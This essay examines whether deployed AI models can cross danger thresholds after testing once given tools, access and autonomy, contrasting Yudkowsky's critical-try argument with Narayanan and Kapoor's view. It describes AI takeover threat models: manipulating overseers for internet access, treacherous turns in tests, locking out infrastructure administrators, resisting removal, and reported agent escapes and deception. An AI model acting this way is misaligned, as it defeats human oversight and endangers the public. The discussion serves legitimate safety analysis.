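# Crossing AI danger thresholds after testing, when tools and access are granted later

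## What pre-release tests measure and what can change afterwards

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release. Some tests look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. The results help the companies decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. For each test, the testers choose which tools to give the model, if any, what instructions it gets and how long it runs. After release, other people set up the same model differently. They connect it to their email, give it a budget, leave it working overnight or write better software around it. A model that passed its tests may therefore become dangerous later without being retrained.

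How likely an AI is to cross a danger threshold after testing depends on whether the danger comes from its own ability, the power people give it, or both combined. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer affects a well-known argument that humanity will get only one real attempt at making the most powerful future systems safe. If a system can become dangerous after release, that attempt could also come after release.

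### One model in four settings

Take one model after its training has ended. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed from here on.

In a text chat, the model can only give the user words. If those words describe a way into a company's server, the user still has to carry out every step. If the model can run code, it can write a program, execute it, read the error message and try again without a person carrying out the steps. With an email account and a payment card, it can write to strangers, rent computers and hire people. An operator can also run several hundred copies at once, using software that passes work among them, and let them work for days before approving anything.

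The model's *capability*, meaning what its trained weights enable it to do given suitable tools and instructions, is the same in all four cases. Its *affordances* grow from case to case. These are the resources and opportunities for acting on the world that people give a system, such as internet access, a bank account or the right to run code. The several hundred copies also need a *scaffold*, software that feeds a model context, lets it call tools and runs it in a loop. And they have a great deal of *autonomy*, meaning they act freely for a long time before a person must approve or check their actions. *Effective capability* is what a model can achieve with the tools, scaffold, permissions and autonomy it has at a given moment. A model that is good at hacking is just as good at it in a chat window, but its effective capability there is much lower, because it can only write text that a person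 would have to act on.

Permissions should be a separate item in that list. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who study loss of control over AI at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish them from affordances. A system may have technical access to a social media site, and so be able to read posts, but not be authorised to publish any, and granting that permission can take one click.

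Testers have to draw out a model's capabilities because they can't read them directly from its weights. They do this by wording the instructions well, supplying tools or training the model a little further on the task, which is called *elicitation*. Elicitation can fall short for a long time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

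### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), another Apollo Research report, provides a more exact vocabulary. It distinguishes three nested sets of potential behaviours.

A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, even before anyone loads it onto a machine. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do in its current environment with its current affordances. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing. Its *reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its current situation. In the report's example, GPT-4 may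 be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

New affordances enlarge a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities constant. Often a *deployer* (any person or organisation that puts a model to use, including its developer, a business customer or a private user) adds a tool, but a system might also obtain one itself. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only outlet is a terminal through which it talks to researchers, and which manipulates them into granting it internet access. On the day of the test, its contextual capabilities are small but its reachable ones are dangerously large, and a tester who looked only at the tools it had that day would miss the difference.

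Instructions are harder to classify. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing prompts and the databases it consults as parts of the system, so changing them can change even its absolute capabilities. They suggest that adding a manual for hacking software to the prompt may give a system skills that the bare model lacked. They treat scaffolding similarly, with the program affecting affordances and the prompts inside it affecting capabilities. If capability is instead tied to the weights, the manual raises only effective capability, but the system can still do more than it could before.

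*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organisations that run AI agents, uses "capability" to mean the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has access to. These include running code, making business transactions and sending official communications. In this sense, a model given a payment card gains a new capability, whereas in the sense tied to the weights, it gains a way to use a capability it already had. Philosophers recognise a similar distinction in how people ordinarily talk about ability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it by separating the claim that a baseball player can hit a home run in general from the claim that he can hit one on the next pitch.

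"Capability alone makes an AI dangerous" is a bold claim if "capability" means what the weights make possible. There is little to argue about if it means what the system can do with its present tools, because that definition already includes the tools.

### What people can change after release

Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, list nine variables that affect how risky a deployment is. They present these as settings a developer can tighten when test results look bad, but people can also loosen most of them later.

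| Variable | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scale | How many users, how many copies running at once, how many applications built on the model |
| Use restrictions | Whether the developer prohibits certain high-stakes applications |
| Generality | One model for many purposes, or narrower versions for particular jobs |
| Autonomy | Answering queries or carrying out tasks; how long the chains of action run; whether the model can define new types of action |
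| Tool use | Web browsing, phone calls, code execution, robots, other software, persistent memory |
| Depth of model access | Whether users can reach all of the model's capabilities, and whether they can fine-tune it (train it further) |
| Oversight and moderation | How closely the provider monitors outputs, and whether filters block some of them |
| Global planning | Whether the model has access to many users' interactions at once and can plan across them |
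| Adjustments to model | Deploying a smaller version, or trying to remove dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning |

Moving from text chat to running several hundred unsupervised copies changes at least four of these factors: scale, autonomy, tool use and oversight. Only fine-tuning and the adjustments in the last row change the model itself.

Some relevant changes are not part of anyone's deployment plan. Users discover new ways of prompting. Shevlane and colleagues say evaluation cannot catch every risk, partly because a model may use other models, built after testing, as tools. They add that society may prove less resilient to powerful AI than expected. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a single model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. Shevlane and colleagues would not go that far. They want testers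 to examine the model both on its own and with such additions, because dangerous abilities in the model can cause harm even in uses that look harmless.

### What a passed test establishes

A *danger threshold* is a level of effective capability at which a developer or regulator believes a model could cause serious harm without added safeguards. Suppose a company sets one for cyberattacks. Its testers give the model a code tool and a simple scaffold, spend some weeks on elicitation, and find that it cannot break into a practice network. This shows only that the model stayed below the threshold with that setup and that amount of elicitation.

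Each part of that sentence limits the result. A later version of the model may differ, a customer may build a better scaffold, and someone with more time or a cleverer prompt may get more out of the same weights. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively show that one is not. A successful break-in during testing therefore shows that the model can break into the network, whatever tools people add later, while a failure shows only that it did not do so under the test conditions.

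A pass is still useful evidence. Testers who give a model more tools and time than any customer will have also learn something about customers' weaker setups. How far a pass extends depends largely on how many tools and how much time the testers allowed, but it does not extend to every setup. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites a statement in which Britain's AI Safety Institute acknowledges that evaluations are not sufficient by themselves and declines to designate any system "safe".

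Sharkey and colleagues use the term *propensities* for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A chatbot may usually refuse to write harmful text that it is able to write, as users show when they trick it into complying. Testers can prove that a capability exists by finding one setting in which it appears, but to establish a propensity they need to test all settings, or at least a representative sample, and the range of possible settings is very large. A model that has only run with narrow access has been observed in only a small part of that range.

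### Company thresholds and the unrecoverable regime

The thresholds in companies' safety policies mark the point at which a company wants stronger safeguards. Stix and colleagues cite two from 2025 that concern AI research itself. Anthropic's is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind's is a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Stix and colleagues note that neither company framed its threshold in terms of losing control of an AI. They add that the state of the art does not seem refined enough to determine the level at which a given capability would pose that threat.

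The *unrecoverable regime* is the set of conditions in which a misaligned AI (one whose aims or behaviour depart from what people intended), or a group of such AIs, could cause harm that humanity could not correct. Even very large harms can be recoverable. Shevlane and colleagues count a risk as "extreme" if it could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and humanity has recovered from greater harms than these.

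Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish "Bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps with heavy losses, from "Strict" loss of control, which is permanent, mainly through human extinction. They searched the literature for scenarios concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence and found twelve, eight Bounded and four Strict. In one Bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal.

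Most of the evidence on the effects of adding tools and scaffolds concerns company thresholds, or the test scores companies base them on. If a better scaffold were found to carry a model past a cyberattack threshold, that would show that a change of setup can move a model across an important threshold, but not how far away the unrecoverable regime is or whether a similar change could reach it.

### The critical-try argument and the date of release

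The argument that humanity gets one attempt is about the unrecoverable regime. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state it plainly in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument's steps are roughly as follows.

1. Developers test AI under conditions where humanity would survive a failure.
2. At some point people use AI under conditions where humanity might not survive a failure.
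3. Nobody could correct a failure of that kind afterwards.
4. So the first use under those conditions has to go right.

That first use is the *first critical try*, a phrase Yudkowsky applies in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* to operation at a dangerous level of intelligence.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical try to the first moment when AIs could take over if they tried. He points out that a try can be critical without being likely to fail. For example, a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, generally because they have learned enough from similar work at lower stakes. Whether AI allows that kind of learning is a separate dispute, which the four steps of the argument don't settle.

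They also leave open when the first critical try takes place. Nothing in them mentions release. To put the try on release day, one needs a further premise:

5. Nothing relevant changes after release.

"Relevant" here covers any change that could turn a survivable failure into an unsurvivable one, whether in tools, permissions, scaffold, autonomy, number of copies or the world around them. If the premise is true, a model whose failures are survivable on release day will stay that way. If it is false, the first critical try can come after release. For example, a company might release a model in March with narrow access, when any failure would be survivable. By September, its customers are running hundreds of copies with payment accounts and no human approval. If that combination makes a failure unsurvivable, the first critical try comes in September, with no new release and no test due.

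An AI system can also cross a danger threshold before release. Shevlane and colleagues want companies to consider testing highly capable models even before their own staff use them, for instance as coding assistants. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a system that learns by interacting with the real world may already have extensive opportunities to affect it during training. Carlsmith writes that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is occurring.

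Premise 5 would hold if no deployer changed the tested setup, but that is hard to believe when customers want the product to do more. It would also hold if deployers changed the setup constantly but the model's capability alone determined whether humanity could survive a failure.

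## The view that capability alone sets the threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) come closest to holding that a model's capability alone determines whether humanity could survive its failures. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to obtain any access people withhold. If they are right, granting tools later hardly affects when the first critical try comes, because a model whose failures would be unsurvivable with the tools was already that dangerous without them.

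### The five cases in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 3, on the first critical try, gives five examples of AIs at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. Two of them mention a nanosystem (molecular-scale machinery), his usual example of a technology that could wipe out humanity.

| Case | What the AI is clever enough to do | What people have to grant it |
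|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a nanosystem | Explicit authorisation to build one |
| (b) | Build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together | Nothing beyond running it |
| (c) | Get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack | Nothing beyond running it |
| (d) | Treat humans as machinery it can manipulate | Any two-way channel with people, which it may also obtain without permission |
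| (e) | Improve itself until it can do (b) or (d) | Nothing beyond running it |

People have to authorise the dangerous act only in case (a). Case (d) requires a channel to people, but every chatbot has one. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky writes that outputs humans look at are probably enough of a channel for an AI much smarter than they are. Case (e) lowers the threshold further, since it counts an AI that can't yet do any of this as dangerous if it could improve itself until it can.

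Yudkowsky sketches how something like (b) could happen. The AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins, and the mixture forms a tiny factory that builds the lethal machinery. The AI needs an internet connection at the start, then relies on commercial services and one helper. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the claim is that a clever enough AI has catastrophic reachable capabilities from almost any starting point.

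Case (a) reflects what Yudkowsky thinks people will need AI for. A weak, safe system does not stop another developer from building a dangerous one, so he argues that somebody will have to use a powerful AI to prevent this. His placeholder for such an act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An AI with that job needs both the ability and the permission to do dangerous things. In case (a), the developer therefore grants that permission deliberately, as the purpose of the whole project, and could do so well before any customer connects a tool.

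Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people will withhold much access. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that developers won't, and that it wouldn't work if they did. AI companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and smaller actors connect newly available models to every tool they can, as soon as they can.

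To explain why confinement would fail anyway, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who follows its instructions for building a new technology. No human could have designed the technology, so Alice does many things she doesn't fully understand, and in effect the AI acts through her without having to trick her. An AI whose advice nobody follows is safe but useless, and it can become useful only by gaining the influence that confinement was meant to deny it.

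Some of the support for this view is thin. Yudkowsky won a bet that he could play the AI in a private chat and persuade the person playing its gatekeeper to let him out, but that was a game between two people with $20 at stake. The book's main scenario is fiction. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, explains that the story shows the company taking precautions so that readers can see how an intelligent AI might get past them.

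Events in 2026 are better evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon got out onto the internet, and that by July agents were hacking other companies. It also describes a similar incident at Anthropic, in which agents deceived people to get what they wanted. An AI evidently does not need to be superintelligent to take access that nobody gave it. These incidents bear out the first half of cases (b) and (c), where the AI gets out. They leave open the second half, where it does something that nobody can correct, because humanity survived them and could respond.

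Others also expect that confinement won't make the most capable systems safe. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in a 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

For an AI that fits any of cases (b) to (e), a customer who connects a payment card in September only saves it some work. The critical try began when someone first ran the model at that level of capability, which may have been months before release, on the developer's own computers. The pre-release tests would then have been part of the try.

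### Before, After and the mock dictator

In the Before and After supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why experience gained "Before" AI could kill everyone may not be enough "After". Developers can safely test an AI only if it does not correctly see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone. Nobody has been able to observe how an AI behaves when it does see that option, which is the case that matters.

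Their analogy is a co-worker, Bob, whom you are considering making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so good conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army that could intimidate parliament.

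Testers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a decisive advantage and train it not to use that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. Being told that you have a weapon is noticeably different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Testers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on a theory of its cognition that nobody has tested under those conditions. By the time that opportunity arises, the AI may also have changed a great deal or built successors that work differently inside.

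They compare this to relying on Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many domains but fails near the speed of light. The advance warnings were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The comparison shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Whether an AI's good behaviour carries over from narrow to wide access is partly an empirical question.

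### Two space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He had grown frustrated with critics who took "one try" to mean that nobody could learn anything beforehand. The essay uses three historical failures to explain what he means by the phrase.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had expected something to go wrong, so they had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to change how the battery discharged, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to correct a space probe remotely is not the same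 as being able to walk over and fix it, because the correction mechanism itself may fail.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had the results of earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and, for practical purposes, exact physical laws, but they could not reproduce eleven months in space on the ground.

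The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929 along much of its border. By Yudkowsky's account, the French command thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell. France had only one chance to fight the war, even though its soldiers had many chances to fight German ones. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to proposals for having several superintelligences police each other, because nobody could try another scheme if the whole of this one failed, however many checks it included.

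He then argues that no one can test lethal levels of superintelligence in a nonlethal way. This is close to true by definition, because testing an AI that has the power to kill everyone already risks killing everyone, which makes that test the critical try. How much this should worry people depends on how different the critical try is from the safe tests before it, and critics reply that many smaller tries come first and teach a good deal.

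None of the three failures involved a machine or an army that became more intelligent. Viking 1 is especially similar to a model that changes after release. It passed its tests, landed safely and worked for years before its own operators made the change that ended the mission in 1982. Nobody had been able to physically repair it since its launch in 1975.

### The trustee with a billion dollars

In the essay's most everyday analogy, too, the person's intelligence barely changes. Yudkowsky writes that you can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by seeing how they handle ten, even if it is the same person and "they're not getting much smarter". The person can work out when stealing is worth it. In the mock dictator example, Bob is likewise no cleverer in the capital than he was in the town.

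Both analogies hold ability roughly fixed and change only how much power people hand over. In an AI version of the trustee analogy, the trustee is a model whose weights no longer change, the ten dollars are a chat window, and the billion is payment accounts and several hundred unsupervised copies. That model becomes dangerous after its tests because of what people grant it. Another of Yudkowsky's analogies, in which a city's philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves, changes both ability and power, since the boy's brain develops and he receives an office. If capability alone set the threshold, the trustee and Bob would be poor illustrations of it.

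Yudkowsky's earlier writing names both routes openly. Arbital's *Context disaster*, from a website that he used to explain alignment ideas, considers what can happen when an AI "becomes smarter or gains more material options", and sets out the problem semi-formally. Let U be the AI's own measure of how good an outcome is and V a measure of what people want, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. Of the plans open to it during testing, the AI picks the one that it expects to score highest on U; call it π₁. Later it can choose from a wider set, and its best plan there is π₂. Disaster strikes when the following holds for the expected values of V:

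V(π₁) > 0 and V(π₂) < 0

An AI that wants people to smile, for instance, will do its tasks well while that is its only way to please them, but may give them heroin once it has that option, even though its goal has not changed. A smarter AI may think of giving them heroin by itself, but a new tool can also make that plan available to an AI that is no smarter than before. *AGI Ruin* has a trace of the same idea. In item 10, Yudkowsky writes that developers must train AI at a safe level of "intelligence*capability", a product of two quantities, and he seems to use "capability" to mean something like the means of acting on the world.

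One possible reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is that the total capability in the world is what counts, since *Irretrievability* concerns the point at which "there is a quantity of machine capability around that can kill you". On that reading, one customer's payment card makes almost no difference, because thousands of others have already connected theirs. But this total is no longer capability in the sense tied to the weights. It grows when people run more copies of the same model, and a copy with accounts and permissions presumably adds more to the danger than a copy that can only chat. So even if no single grant matters much, the grants together could still push the world over the threshold without anyone training a new model.

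They could also point out that a capable AI foresees later grants of tools and access, so it has a reason to behave well in tests to secure them. Arbital calls this a treacherous turn, in which the AI acts as its programmers want until it has "the intelligence or material power" to do otherwise. In that case, the decisive mistake is giving the AI the wrong aims in training, and the later grant only determines when people find out.

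This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that the failure can't be corrected before the access is granted. Until then, the developer can still retrain the model, switch it off or refuse the access. Carlsmith defines the critical try as the first moment when AIs could take over if they tried. By that definition, an AI that has to wait for people to widen its access still reaches the critical try when they grant that access.

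A further reply is that nobody should build such an AI. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* proposes that an AI should stay safe even if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful, and that developers should treat any predicted failure of this test as a bug. If NASA learned that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's software crash and its engines explode, it would fix the software, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. An AI that is harmless only because it lacks a bank account already has such a bug when it is released. This standard for designers is hard to fault, but if developers release models that don't meet it, the date when those models become dangerous still matters, just as NASA would want to know when the planets will align if it had already launched the rocket.

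### Systems that cannot get access unaided

The view is weakest for AIs that could do unrecoverable harm with wide access but could not obtain that access themselves. Case (a) requires only that an AI could do the harm if people authorised it. Cases (b) to (e) require more capability, because the AI has to get past the lack of authorisation. Yudkowsky puts all five in one list and doesn't say how far apart the two levels of capability are. For any system between them, the access people grant it determines whether humanity could survive its failure.

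Few systems may fit case (a) without also fitting case (b). The 2026 incidents suggest that AIs learn to get online without permission long before they can build anything like a nanosystem. If skills keep arriving in that order, an AI that can build one will also be able to get online without permission. But internet access is one of the easier things to take. Bob is dangerous as dictator because an army obeys him, and he couldn't have gained that obedience by breaking into a server. Authority over a power grid or a military command also depends on many people agreeing to act on a system's decisions. An AI that needs this kind of power has to wait for people to grant it, unless it can manipulate them as thoroughly as in case (d).

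The speed at which AI development passes through the gap also matters. In Patel's interview, Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development. At that pace, the most advanced models might spend only months between the two levels. Customers would have little time to grant the tools or access that would take a model over the threshold before a stronger model could cross it without them. If progress is slower, people could spend years adding tools and permissions to models in the gap.

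The view also doesn't apply to the lower danger thresholds in companies' safety policies, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it does. A model that can break into a corporate network with a code tool, but can't get the tool by itself, crosses a cyberattack threshold when someone gives it the tool.

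## The view that granted power sets the threshold

If a model can break into a network only after someone gives it a code tool, that person decides whether the model becomes dangerous. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think most AI risks depend on people's choices in roughly this way. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely and doubt that training can make a model impossible to misuse, but they are fairly optimistic because they think people can limit how much power AI gets.

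### Why a model can't recognise a phishing email

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start with phishing, where an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on something. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

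They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. A model that never stated a falsehood could still help with disinformation, because someone could have it summarise news stories accurately and add the misleading context themselves. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

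Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context. Testers who attack a model to see whether anyone could misuse it will always find that someone could. They would do better to find out what attackers can newly do with the latest models, so that others can prepare. Most of the defences would then sit outside the model, like the scanners that already filter phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

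This argument is mainly about misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. Its proponents think it also applies, less strongly, to accidents and several other failures. The critical-try argument is about an AI with the wrong aims. A model that writes a phishing email has no information about the plan it is helping with, whereas a misaligned AI would have its own plan and could pursue it wherever people used it.

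Cullen O'Keefe replied in 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and it takes skill to tell which is which. He is clearly right about content that is harmful whoever asks for it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children. His point also seems to apply to misaligned aims, since a developer who managed to train away a tendency to deceive would have removed it from every later setting. It doesn't apply to the phishing email, because training can't give a model information that the attacker keeps from it.

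Engineers in older industries already judge safety by context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that poses different dangers and needs different precautions depending on where it works. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

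One of the three also advised on an electric motor that manufacturers could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in several other arrangements. Analysing the motor meant considering all of these arrangements, which was harder than analysing a single vehicle. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its developer knows even less about what customers will connect it to.

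### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to misaligned AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They propose replacing "intelligence" with capability and power, where power is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. They resemble a model whose weights have hardly changed but which now has far more tools and access.

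The essay describes two steps to losing control of AI. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that an AI with enormous power won't use it against humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They think a highly capable AI can remain safe if people don't let it acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe.

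Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor suggest come from other fields. Under the security principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it passes a preset limit, and designers can make a system's actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in requiring a person to approve every action, since that person often approves actions without really checking them or loses out to a competitor who skips the check.

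Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to grant AI power slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to pass many such tests long before anyone let it make consequential decisions.

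One of their own examples suggests that this doesn't always happen. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adopters are cautious with complex models. But these hospitals used the tool in caring for real patients before anyone knew how it would perform there.

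Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is a closer parallel to a model that changes after its tests. It began to behave bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Users caused the problem by talking for longer, without adding a tool or retraining anything. The stakes were low, so this failure supports the hope that people will learn from early mistakes while those mistakes still do little harm.

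The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large gap in a view about granted power, because control of weapons is among the most dangerous powers anyone could grant an AI. The essay also predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Yudkowsky assumes the opposite in his case (d), where an AI treats people as machinery it can manipulate. If the prediction is wrong, an AI may be able to talk people into giving it power they had meant to withhold.

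Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main idea in 2026 but have qualified it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan argued that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. In their 2025 essay, they had considered this possibility but thought a gradual increase in AI's role in research more likely. Narayanan also discussed the framework in October on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

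In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of those effects more than progress in capabilities does. They see alignment as only one of many defences and want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, to become central. The qualification about self-improvement matters because slow adoption outside a company does little to slow what its AI does inside. A system that rapidly improved itself within the company could become dangerous before any hospital, bank or government had decided whether to trust it.

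### Bob's career

If people hand over power in steps, they get many chances to find out how an AI behaves. A company might let its AI read email for six months before letting it send any, then wait another year before letting it spend money. If people can survive a failure at one step, they can use what they learn at the next. On this view, the important dates are those on which people grant the AI more power, so release day has no special importance.

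Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, develops this argument in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025) and the discussion beneath it. Responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Bob, the mock dictator, he points out that AI development will produce many Bobs. Early Bobs do an intern's work. Later ones become junior workers, then senior workers who manage teams of other Bobs. One might eventually become the real mayor of a town, and a later one might run a province or a country.

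The last promotion could come as a surprise only if all the earlier Bobs had seemed perfectly helpful. They would have had to hide their true intentions without a single slip, at a stage when they couldn't do any other task perfectly. Barak thinks this is very unlikely, though he doesn't call it impossible. He expects people to see a series of increasingly large failures, but admits they might explain these away and still end up in a very bad place. In that case, he writes, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

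Barak accepts that granted power can be dangerous. He expects AI models to become deeply integrated into infrastructure if progress continues, and thinks they could then cause damage as severe as human extinction if all of them suddenly acted maliciously. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI can partly make up for a lack of power with intelligence, for example by hacking a power grid it doesn't control, but he expects this to be difficult.

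His Bobs also become more capable with each generation, so his argument isn't about power alone. If it were, the same Bob would get every promotion. Each job would then be better evidence about the next, because the Bob who runs the town would have the same weights as the Bob who behaved well as an intern. But as mayor he would still face temptations that he never faced as an intern.

### First try or last try

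Matthew Barnett had made a similar case on 24 June 2024, in a comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tom Barnes had announced this donor guide for the charity Founders Pledge. The guide said that people must align a powerful AI on the first try. Barnett considered two possible meanings of this claim.

"First try" could mean that the first general AI system will kill everyone if it is misaligned. Barnett thought this was wrong, because AI systems were already fairly general in 2024 and were nowhere near able to disempower humanity. He expected many attempts at aligning such systems before any became more powerful than the rest of humanity combined, with each attempt providing evidence about the next. "First try" could instead mean the last system people build before they lose control, but he thought "last try" was a better name for that. He added that AI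 would probably do much of the research behind such a system, so it might not be humanity's try.

Irreversibility could also mean that people can't undo the decision to deploy AI widely. Barnett agreed that this might be true, but said the same of the internet and electricity. He thought this kind of irreversibility was too common to justify any particular AI policy.

The change of name corrects a real misunderstanding, but it doesn't refute the critical-try argument. In that argument, "first" counts only attempts whose failure would rule out any further attempts, so the thousandth attempt to build a safe AI can also be the first with everything at stake. Barnett and Barak add the claim that the earlier attempts teach people enough to get the critical one right.

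### Whether many safe steps make a safe journey

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that people can learn from their failures before the gap, but a failure after it kills them. Even if they cross the gap gradually, the lessons they learned before it must still hold after it. He is in effect accusing Barak of a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. People may get many tries at the individual steps but only one at the whole transition, as in his Maginot Line example.

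Another commenter described this as a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. Suppose developers align a superintelligent AI this year and a smarter one next year. Each success gives them more time to improve their methods, but if the third attempt fails, the first two successes no longer help. Small risks also add up. If each of fifty grants of power carried an independent 1% chance of a failure that nobody could correct, the chance of getting through all fifty would be only about 60%. Those odds would improve if lessons from earlier grants made later ones safer.

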